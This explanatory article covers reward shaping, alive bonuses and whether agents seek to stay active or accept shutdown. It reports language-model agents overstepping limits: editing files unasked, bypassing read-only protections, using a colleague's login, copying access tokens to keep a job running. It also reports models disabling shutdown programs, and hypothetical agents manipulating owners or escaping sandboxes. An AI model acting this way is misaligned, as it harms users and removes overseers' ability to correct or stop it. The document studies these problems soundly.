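With γ = 0.9, the agent stops at the first restaurant with a quality of at least 0.76, after trying about four on average. With γ = 0.99, the threshold rises to 0.91 and the agent tries about 11, and with γ = 0.999, it rises to 0.97 and the agent tries about 33. An agent that plans further ahead explores more, but it still ends up at the same restaurant every day. It would have reason to try others again only if their quality could change.

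Because this agent explores only as a means, it has no reason to keep exploring after it has found what it wants, which is attractive to anyone worried about activity goals. But if it chose meals for a whole city by the same rule, it would serve everyone the same dish forever. Yudkowsky argues that an agent wouldn't acquire human boredom just by reasoning well about exploration, so designers who want variety have to specify it. They could lower the task reward for a meal when the diner has had it recently. The agent would then vary the menu to suit the diners and still have no reason to stay active once that task was done.

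## How to keep a training bonus from changing the final behaviour

A learner that gets stuck may need a bonus, but its designers usually don't want the bonus to affect what it does after it has learned. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short road where each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding 3 for every step forward makes that step worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. Going one step forward and one step back then gains 1, so without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal.

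### Bonuses that cancel along a path

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along Klassen's road also add 3 for a step forward, but they subtract 3 for a step back. A round trip now loses 2, as it did without a bonus.

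This form is called potential-based shaping. Over a path of N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it is added once and subtracted once with the same discount. If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change where it started. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. This holds even if the potential describes the states badly, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out.

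If the path does end, the agent's choices affect which state it ends in, so that state's potential can change which choices the agent prefers. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any γ above about 0.1, the bonus makes the agent prefer the state with no reward. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the last step, but the same problem can then arise one step before. His later solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit.

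Suppose the delivery robot's episode ends at the shelf, and its potential starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 with each step of progress. With γ = 0.9, the first five steps earn about 0.295 in discounted bonuses. The sixth step delivers the parcel, the potential drops from 0.5 to 0, and the robot loses the same discounted amount. The bonuses guide the robot to the shelf but add nothing to its return.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus that depends only on single steps will change the best policy in at least one environment. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, as when the bonus of 0.01 for new squares left the robot's route unchanged.

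### A payment for ending the episode

It is tempting to conclude that an agent gets no bonus for going round in a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects this: every step of a loop can carry a positive bonus, and only the discounted total is fixed. That makes it possible to turn an alive bonus into potential-based shaping. Let the potential be −c/(1 − γ) in every state before the end and 0 at the end. Each step before the last then earns c, and the last step earns c/(1 − γ). For an episode of N steps:

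- Steps before the last: c + γc + … + γᴺ⁻²c = c(1 − γᴺ⁻¹)/(1 − γ)
- Last step: γᴺ⁻¹ × c/(1 − γ)
- Total: c/(1 − γ)

The total does not depend on N, so the bonus no longer gives the agent a reason to delay. In the earlier example, where an agent with γ = 0.99 stood next to a goal worth 10 and received 0.2 per step, the extra reward for ending is 20.

| Reward | Finish now | Wait one step, then finish | Never finish | Switched off now, without payment |
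|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 10 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal and alive bonus | 10 | 10.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Goal, alive bonus and payment | 30 | 29.9 | 20 | 0 |

The last row equals the first plus 20, except in the final column. If someone switches the agent off and the training software doesn't count this as an ending, the agent loses 30 compared with finishing. It would lose only 10 with no bonus and at most 20 with the plain alive bonus, so the fix for delay gives the agent more reason to avoid shutdown.

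Withholding the reward at shutdown also gives the agent a reason to end the episode early in another way. Suppose there is a 1% chance of shutdown without the reward after each step, and the agent can give up at any time and receive the reward of 20. It should then abandon any goal more than 35 steps away. If shutdown also gave a reward of 20, the agent would lose nothing by continuing and would walk to the goal from any distance.

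The size of the compensating reward at the end of an episode has to match the agent's discount factor. If the designers raise γ to 0.999 without recalculating that reward, finishing is still worth 30 but waiting forever is worth 200. Some endings should not trigger this reward. Robotics researchers use alive bonuses partly to discourage falls, and a robot that received c/(1 − γ) for falling would have no more reason to stay upright than it would without the bonus. The researchers could give the compensating reward for reaching the goal and withhold it for falls, deliberately changing the best policy.

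Designers can program the software to give a robot a reward when it is shut down during training, but a deployed robot usually receives no rewards. When someone unplugs it, the shutdown reward can help only through what the robot learned in training, and a robot that was never shut down during training may have learned nothing about shutdown.

### Bonuses that depend on the whole history

A potential that depends only on the current state can't express novelty, because whether a square is new depends on where the agent has been. Lidayan and colleagues therefore give a potential φ to the agent's entire history h, with the bonus

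F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

The first theorem concerns meta-learning, in which an outer program trains an agent's whole way of learning. Bonuses of this form never change which way of learning is best, and no other form guarantees this. In a test, each agent got ten pulls on a gambling machine with two arms, one that paid out 10% of the time and one that paid out 90%. The bonus was based on how often the agent had pulled whichever arm had paid out first. When the bonus was added as a plain reward, training produced agents that stuck with the worse arm whenever it paid out first. Used as a potential, it sped up learning, and the agents still reached the best strategy.

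In ordinary training, the agent tries a policy for an episode, adjusts it and starts the next episode with its history intact. The bonuses over one episode of N steps add up to γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ) − φ(hₜ). The first term depends on what the agent does during the episode, so the bonuses can change which policy scores best. Setting the final potential to zero would prevent this, but Lidayan and colleagues reject that approach when the potential measures information, because information keeps some of its value after an episode ends.

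They instead require a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. An example is the number of squares the robot has ever entered, which can only rise and stops at nine. Such a potential eventually has almost no room left to rise, so it can give almost no advantage to any policy the agent settles on. The second theorem states that for any margin, however small, there is a point in training after which a policy that maximises the combined reward is within that margin of the best policy for the task. It doesn't specify when that point comes.

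This argument holds only if the potential has an upper limit and never falls. Without an upper limit, an agent could raise its potential in every episode, for example by counting different images on a screen that never repeats one. If the potential could fall, an agent could raise it again after each fall. For example, prediction error rises when an agent watches a noisy television and falls when it looks away, so a policy of ending each episode in front of the screen would keep its advantage.

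The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Once the robot has entered all nine squares, its potential stays at 9, so with γ = 0.9 each further step has a bonus of −0.9. This step penalty would favour ending the episode early, so the training software must apply all the remaining bonuses at once when an episode ends early, much like the correction for the alive bonus but with the opposite sign.

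Lidayan and colleagues tried this on a version of the noisy television problem. An agent started at one end of a row of eight positions, and the only reward was at the other end. In the second and third positions, it could watch a television, and watching moved it at random between the two. With a large enough bonus for prediction error, the agent reliably ended up watching television and earned almost no task reward.

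The researchers then split the bonus into two potentials. One was a fixed model's error at recognising the current position. The other was the best accuracy the agent's own model had reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, which random channel changes can't keep improving. Agents with the new bonus found the reward sooner than agents with no bonus and didn't get stuck. However, the researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand, raising them from 0 at the start to 3 in the half of the row that contained the reward. The result is therefore better evidence that the converted bonus is safe than that it explores well.

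The Mountain Car experiment is a harder test. A car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other, and it loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. The researchers compared three bonuses based on the car's distance from the lowest point:

- A reward of four times the current distance made the car explore further at first, but it learned to avoid the goal and go on collecting. At any distance above 0.25, this reward is larger than the penalty of 1 per step, so it acts as an alive bonus.
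- Using the current distance as a potential left the best policy unchanged but didn't help the car learn, possibly because it lost the bonus each time it rolled back.
- Using the greatest distance so far as a potential, smoothed over time, got the car to the goal sooner without teaching it to avoid the goal.

Even if a theorem guarantees that a bonus won't change the best policy, the bonus may not be useful. The designers still had to find a potential that represented what the car needed to learn.

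### Fading, separating and constraining the bonus

According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method for turning any bonus that depends on single steps into a potential-based one can still change the best policy, as other researchers later showed. Those researchers proposed a simpler method called PIES, which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes. PIES lowers the weight of the bonus until it reaches zero, so only the task reward is left at the end of training.

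Fading a bonus removes the incentive, but the agent still has to unlearn what the bonus taught it. If an alive bonus falls steadily from 0.2 to 0 in the example above, the best policy for the first half of training is never to finish. An agent that learns this well will have hardly any experience of the goal when the second half begins. This delay in unlearning has occurred in practice, when the two-legged robot kept doing the splits after its entropy reward had faded.

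It is also unclear how fast to fade the bonus. Chen, Hong and colleagues found in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) that fading a novelty bonus usually beat keeping it constant in Atari games. But in some games, such as Carnival, their adaptive method needed more exploration near the end of training. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the best schedule as an open problem and uses simulated evolution to search for one.

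Another approach is to train two policies. One receives the bonus and gathers experience, and the other learns from that experience using only the task reward. Norman and Clune trained their pair of policies this way. If the designers deploy only the second policy, it doesn't matter to them what behaviour the bonus makes optimal. However, the second policy has to learn from actions it might never have chosen, which is difficult. Chen and colleagues tested a version that penalised the two policies for diverging. On games where a novelty bonus normally helps, it had an average score of 1.5, where an agent with no bonus scores 1. Their other methods with a bonus averaged between about 380 and 440, though these averages are very uncertain.

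Chen and colleagues' own method keeps the bonus but doesn't let it reduce task reward. In its ideal form, the agent maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, subject to earning as much task reward as the best possible policy. Since nobody knows what the best policy would earn, the method trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as a yardstick. The main policy learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus,

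and α rises whenever the main policy earns less task reward than the yardstick. When the main policy is ahead, α falls and the bonus counts for more.

They first tried it in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new places every episode. An agent with an ordinary novelty bonus kept going to look at the dots and did worse than one with no bonus. The constrained agent did best. Its α fell at first, levelled off when it found the goal and then rose as it learned to return there.

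Across 61 Atari games, an agent with the ordinary bonus had a 49% chance of beating one with no bonus. The constrained agent had a 65% chance of beating the agent with no bonus and a 59% chance of beating one with a fading bonus. The constrained agent's advantage was less consistent when a different curiosity bonus was used.

The constraint protects only task reward, so it is of limited use against the side effects of activity goals. After the delivery robot has put the parcel on the shelf, everything it can do earns the same task reward. Any behaviour then satisfies the constraint, and the bonus alone determines what the robot does. A robot with a novelty bonus will probably keep looking around, and one with an alive bonus will probably go to the charger and avoid the off switch. A potential-based bonus would not favour any of these options over the others.

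### Whether a drive outlasts its bonus

The theorems compare the returns of different policies, but they don't establish what a trained network will pursue. A network trained with a bonus could keep seeking what the bonus rewarded after its designers remove it, even if the bonus never changed which policy was best. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of this.

One theoretical result suggests that a training bonus need not have a lasting effect. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that certain learners make the same updates with a potential-based bonus as they would with no bonus and different initial guesses about each action's value. With enough experience of every action, these learners correct the guesses. Large neural networks are different because what they learn in one situation affects their behaviour in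 others, and their starting point can affect the result of training.

Further training on the task reward also discourages a leftover drive only where acting on it lowers that reward. A robot that detours to look into a box on its way to the shelf delivers later and receives less reward, so training discourages the detour. If it looks into boxes after the delivery, it loses no reward, so training does not discourage the habit. Separate policies may not prevent this either, because they often share part of a network. Chen and colleagues' two policies share the layers that process images, and the researchers had to add an extra term to training to keep one policy from degrading the other.

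The closest evidence from language models is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it scored answers with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but as mentions increased under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

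OpenAI removed the reward and retired the personality, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Many of its fine-tuning examples contained the words. This shows that a bonus can also have lasting effects when developers train a new model on answers that an older model wrote under the bonus's influence. It doesn't show that a habit survives after its reward is removed, and it involves a fondness for goblin metaphors rather than a drive.

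The "calculator hacking" that began with GPT-5.1 and continued in GPT-5.4 would be better evidence only if OpenAI had corrected the faulty reward before training GPT-5.4. It also shows how testers could miss a leftover habit. Williams and colleagues predicted from simulated conversations that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the actual rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

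A direct test would need two groups of agents, one trained with a bonus that the designers later removed and one that never had it. Both would continue training on the task reward until they performed equally well. The researchers would then compare what the agents do after finishing the task, when looking into boxes doesn't reduce their task reward. If the first group opened more boxes, the bonus would have had a lasting effect. To find out whether that effect was a drive or only a habit, the researchers could replace the boxes with unfamiliar containers, or make the agents give up a little task reward to look inside.

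## What language-model agents do without a task

To find out whether an agent has a drive to stay active, researchers need to see what it does when it has nothing useful left to do. This is harder with a language model than with a robot, because a language model receives text, produces an answer and then does nothing until the next call. If it seems active all day, that is because other software keeps calling it.

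### How software keeps a model running

A typical agent program sends the model a task and a record of what has happened so far. If the model's reply includes a tool call, such as a command to run, the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

Developers can also build the program so that it never ends. It can call the model again after every final answer, using that answer as the next input. It can also call the model on a timer, for example to check for new messages, or respond to each attempt to finish with an instruction to keep going. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* run as permanent services, each with an owner, an email account and a virtual machine that keeps its files.

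When a timer triggers each call to a model, the agent's continued activity is not evidence of a drive in the model or a bonus in training. A timer that goes off every half hour produces 48 calls a day with any model. If the developers replaced the model with a one-line program that always answered "nothing to do", the log would still show 48 answers a day. Even if an entropy term in training had taught the model to ramble, only the length of each answer would change, and the timer would still determine whether another call followed.

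Looking at what the model does with each call is more informative. A model with no reason to continue could reply in one line, use an exit if there is one, or ask for fewer wake-ups, while one with a drive to stay active would tend to invent work and ignore the exit. Researchers can see this difference only if the software offers the model those choices.

### Eighteen runs with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) put six models in a continuous loop and gave them no task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs. After each cycle, the software called the model again with its notes from that cycle. The agents could store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when an agent wrote first. They could not run code or act on the outside world.

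Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In systematic production, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In methodological self-inquiry, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In recursive conceptualisation, it philosophised about its own nature.

| Model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
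| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent started with the behaviour of ant colonies and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails. It wrote a program to test the algorithm but couldn't run it, and spent the last cycle finding four bugs by reasoning through the code. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator. When it reread its notes about itself first instead, it concluded that it couldn't predict its behaviour in such detail and planned to predict broader categories of action. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems and chaos theory, using each to describe itself.

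All 18 agents kept busy, but largely because of the set-up. Szeider told the agents that they could "do what you want", but also that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that answered "nothing to do" ten times would have disobeyed those instructions. It also couldn't have ended the run, because the agents had no way to stop the loop.

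The software could also push agents towards variety. It compared each cycle's reflections with earlier ones and warned the agent if their similarity score exceeded 70%, with a stronger warning above 80%. The agents could ignore these warnings, which rarely appeared in runs of only ten cycles. The warnings would matter more in a longer run, because an agent that changed the subject after one might seem to prefer novelty.

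The results are better evidence that models differ in what they do without a task. But Szeider ran each model only three times and used low temperature settings, which make repeated runs more alike by reducing the role of chance in choosing each word. Low temperature can't fully explain why some models were consistent, because Grok 4 had a temperature of zero and still showed a different pattern in each run. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design.

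The operator's replies also affected the results. The Gemini agent that tried to predict its own actions had begun by asking about its purpose, and the operator told it the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. Szeider later ran the same six models another 18 times without letting them send messages. Methodological self-inquiry disappeared, and the models that had shown it before now fell into one of the other two patterns. Agents seem to have needed someone to talk to in order to keep up self-inquiry, which makes it a poor candidate for a drive. The other two patterns persisted, but the agents still had no task and no way to exit.

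In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, researchers let a language-model agent set its own tasks and keep what it learned from one run to the next. It could propose and solve tasks, but it was sensitive to the wording of the prompt and tended to set itself the same tasks repeatedly. This repetition suggests that the agent had no strong drive for novelty, though an agent with such a drive might still repeat itself if its memory were poor.

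An agent's statement that it wants to continue, or to rest, is weak evidence of a drive, because self-reports can shift after a tool call that does nothing. Szeider (2026), in *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, describes a test in which four models had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt with a new requirement. With each tool call, the agent rated how unpleasant its situation was from 1 to 7. The ratings rose as the failures mounted, and fell by 1.17 points on average after the agent used a tool that supposedly reset its state but had no effect.

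### Agents that could have stopped

Studies that give agents a real choice between acting and stopping are more useful, although these agents do have a task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models were 21 percentage points more accurate when they should act than when they should hold back. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, at 91.7% against 43.6%.

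These results show a bias towards acting, but an agent can also keep acting because it doesn't notice a reason to stop. Chen and colleagues' broken coding environments help separate the two problems. After about 7.5 steps on average, their agents had enough evidence to tell that they needed outside help, but they then made another 38.9 tool calls. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, cut these further calls to 17.5. The agents could already end a run by marking their work as unverified, so the difference was that they now had a clearly acceptable way to stop without finishing.

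In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never reached the 80-step limit when they needed outside help and lacked the hand-over tool, while Kimi K2.5 reached it in more than 80% of such runs. With the tool, that rate fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5.

Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool without a reminder. Chen and colleagues wrote a monitor that detected combinations of errors that suggested the model was blocked, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. The monitor then prompted the model to review what work was still possible. With these prompts, the share of blocked runs in which the model asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When the researchers repaired the environment after such a request, the model could resume the task, and the share of blocked tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

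The hand-over tool made it easier to stop, but in ten runs with it, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, agents gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also continue by extending its task. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user from there. They ran 900 tests across three scenarios and three models.

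In the scenario closest to having no task, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek replied that it had already made the change.

These rates may overstate the problem. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the automated judge on three, all of which involved edits to comments or documents rather than working code. With an adjustment for how the sample was chosen, only 55% of the sessions the judge flagged would count by the checker's standard. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule, which covers any change to a file.

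The agents also had some reason to think the user wanted a change, because they had joined sessions in which an agent was already writing code. In one session, Kimi reasoned that a question about a better way to handle builds might be an invitation to implement one. A model that guesses wrongly about what the user wants is still pursuing a task, although the result may look much like restlessness to the user.

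In another scenario, the agent had to change a read-only file. The models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against this, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. In the remaining scenario, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was available. The models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often. Each model was therefore worst in one scenario, which counts against explaining all three behaviours by a single drive that is stronger in some models than in others.

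Overreach also depends on what the user states in advance. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted actions outside the permitted scope, such as deleting unrelated files. In paired scenarios, Claude Code exceeded the scope in 17.1% of cases when the prompt didn't state it, and in none when it did. The agent may have had trouble working out the limits for itself, which is a simpler explanation than a drive to stay active that the stated limits outweighed but did not remove.

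The surrounding software also seems to matter. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same benchmark as covering four agent products and about 7,500 runs. Products that let an agent proceed freely had substantially more unrequested actions than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Asking interrupts the loop, so it can prevent overreach even if the model's tendencies stay the same.

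Developers have seen overreach outside such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, though still rarely. In an OpenAI case cited by Lim and Neo, a user asked the model to keep a job running, and it copied access tokens to another machine to restart the job when it stalled. By contrast, The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 deleted several users' files because it mishandled the setting that identifies their home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake, and nothing in The Decoder's report suggests the model was trying to prolong its work.

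In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure curiosity as a form of overreach. They combined the share of 200 ambiguous queries on which a model asks for clarification with the share of 150 multiple-choice questions on which it chooses to explore something unknown even though doing so is less safe.

### Is training for persistence the cause?

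Many developers and researchers suspect that models overreach and fail to stop because training rewards persistence. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot AI speculates that training on long tasks made its model Kimi K3 too proactive. Chen and colleagues make a similar conjecture about rewards for completed tasks.

Suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for a solved task and 0 for anything else, with no penalty for extra steps. An agent that gets stuck at step 8 of 80 earns 0 if it hands the problem over. Trying for another 72 steps can't lower its reward, and even a 1% chance of success makes continuing the better choice. Such training could plausibly produce a great deal of futile effort without giving the agent an activity goal, since solving the task would end the effort.

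None of these studies shows that training for persistence is the cause. To show that, researchers would have to compare two copies of one model whose training differed only in how much it rewarded persistence. GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 differ in many other ways, as do Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Persistence also may not be a single trait. GPT-5.6 never used up its steps when it got stuck during the tests by Chen and colleagues, yet the same model copied access tokens to keep a job running.

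Instructions may also contribute. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that OpenAI links GPT-5.6's overreach to its persistence at high reasoning effort, and that the effect grows when system prompts urge the model to persist. If this second-hand account is accurate, developers could reduce some of the overreach by changing the prompt, without retraining the model.

### Interfering with a shutdown

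In some tests, models have interfered with their own shutdown. Typically, researchers give an agent a series of problems and warn it partway through that a program will soon turn off its computer. Some models have disabled or rewritten that program so that they could go on to the next problem. Interference usually becomes much rarer when researchers clearly tell the agent that allowing the shutdown takes priority over finishing the problems, but it doesn't always disappear.

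This is a serious failure of control, but an unfinished task is enough to explain it. Like the delivery robot that still has its parcel, the model has work left to do. An agent with an activity goal would also have reason to resist shutdown after solving the last problem, but in these tests the shutdown comes while problems remain.

The agents in Szeider's experiment had no task that a shutdown could interrupt, and none of them tried to continue beyond the end of the session or asked for more capabilities. This is weak support for the view that models resist shutdown for the sake of a task, because the agents had no tool for prolonging a session and Szeider had told them that another call would follow every answer.

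## Whether a safe agent can be content to stop

An agent that worked only when it had a task, and otherwise rested, would avoid most of the side effects of an activity goal. A task reward alone doesn't produce such an agent, because it leaves the delivery robot indifferent between resting and pacing once the parcel is on the shelf. A small penalty for each move makes resting the better choice. At 0.01 per move, with γ = 0.9, the six-step delivery is still worth about 0.54, and any further move lowers the robot's score. Waiting and being off both score zero, so the robot rests and has no reason to avoid the off switch.

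This works because the goal covers one parcel. If it covered every parcel that might ever arrive, the robot would have a reason to stay on and wait for the next. Researchers have proposed several designs that deal with stopping more directly.

### Goals that can be satisfied

A homeostatic goal is to keep some quantity near a target, so that too much is as bad as too little. Designers often score it as

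reward = −(target − actual)².

With a target of 20 °C, rooms at 17 °C and 23 °C both score −9. The agent gains nothing by heating the room past 20 °C, and like a thermostat, it can stop when the room stays at that temperature without its help.

However, this reward is never above zero, so it works like a step penalty, and an agent that expects the room to drift gets the most reward by turning itself off. Adding a constant to make the reward positive would create an alive bonus. If the agent instead cares about the room itself, including after its own shutdown, it has a reason to stay on and correct the drift. A homeostatic goal therefore limits how much an agent does, but doesn't determine whether it will prefer to stay on or shut down.

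A model can also fail to follow a goal that calls for rest. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a level within 10 units of a target for 100 steps. On each step the model chose how much to add, and then a random change moved the level, downwards on average. When the level was outside the permitted range, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance from the target. Both models mostly kept the level within range, and added nothing when it was already high.

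With two independent levels, the models often started well and then kept adding to one level. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 325 units at step 99, which left that level 10,984 above its target. Each unit added also earned 1 point, so the rewards weren't purely homeostatic, but the 325 points gained were far smaller than the penalty of about 110,000. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or reverting to a habit of maximising. Copying fits this run well, because the additions mostly rose by five at a time. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

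### Goals with a time limit

Another design scores the agent only on what happens before a deadline. Nothing the agent achieves after the deadline affects its score, so a small penalty for moving is again enough to make it rest. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists this design among the existing proposals for agents that accept shutdown.

A deadline also reduces the value of spare resources. For example, the robot that gets a reward of 1 for each step it is on might have several chargers, each with a 1% chance of breaking at every step. If only the first 20 steps count, without discounting, its expected return is 18.2 with one charger, 19.8 with two and 19.97 with three. The third charger adds less than a fifth of a step on average, so almost any inconvenience in getting or keeping it would outweigh the benefit.

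Before the deadline, though, the agent still has just as much reason to avoid an early shutdown, and it has no reason to care about what happens after it. A cleaning robot whose reward counts until six o'clock would leave a tank of solvent open at one minute to six if closing it took time from cleaning, even if the fumes then filled the building overnight. Its designers would have to penalise leaving the tank open, and they can only penalise dangers they foresee. If the software reads the time from a clock that the robot can reset, the robot can earn more by turning the clock back.

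### Agents that want to be turned off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AIs whose only final goal is being shut down. People would control the off switch and offer shutdown in exchange for useful work. The agent turns itself off once the task is finished, so this is the only design that gives an agent a positive reason to stop. Goldstein and Robinson also expect the design to act as a trip wire. If an AI became able to reach the switch without doing the work, it would turn itself off, and people would learn that it had that ability.

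*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a version with two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The AI starts in a weak inner sandbox, and a shutdown button lies just outside it, within a much stronger outer one. Any dangerous ability should be enough to open the inner sandbox. For example, visiting a particular website could open it, so an AI that gained free access to the web could immediately shut itself down. An AI that can't get out pursues its secondary goal of helping people.

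The best-known objection is that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose shutdown is worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and doing the job honestly takes six steps, for a return of 0.59. If the agent can alarm its owner into shutting it down in three steps, with a 90% chance of success, the return is 0.73. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. In the example, greater patience would help, since without discounting the honest job is worth 1 and alarming the owner is worth 0.9. But patience makes another of Conitzer's worries more serious, which is that the AI will delay its shutdown while it makes major changes in the world to ensure that the plan succeeds.

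Training could also lead an agent to value steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers such an agent, which could then have a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps indefinitely.

Even if the design is safe, it may not be useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent seeking shutdown will shut itself down instead of doing useful work. Conitzer's sandboxes are meant to prevent this, but an AI might still waste effort trying to get out. People might also come to depend on an AI that finds its way out years later. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves, though it would be hard to be sure that a puzzle was of that kind.

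### Agents that don't care how long they run

An agent can cause trouble by wanting to stay on or by wanting to be off, but it is hard to design one that wants neither. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even to their own detriment.

His solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent may prefer one ten-step run to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run, however good either is. Thornley's example is an agent that makes paperclips and can spend resources on resisting shutdown:

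| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is and compares the options within each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it. The argument depends on resistance using up something the agent values, which it nearly always does.

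Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grids where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. An agent played the same grid many times without remembering which lengths it had chosen before, and it received less reward for lengths it had already chosen often. With two lengths available and a discount of 0.9, repeating the first choice in the second round multiplies the reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose a length at random.

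On new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for choosing evenly between lengths and for collecting the coins available in the length they chose. By this second measure, they collected 11% to 18% more of the available coins than agents trained with an ordinary reward. A language model scored 0.96 and 1.0, but it only had to pick one of five written options, a much simpler task than controlling an agent in the world.

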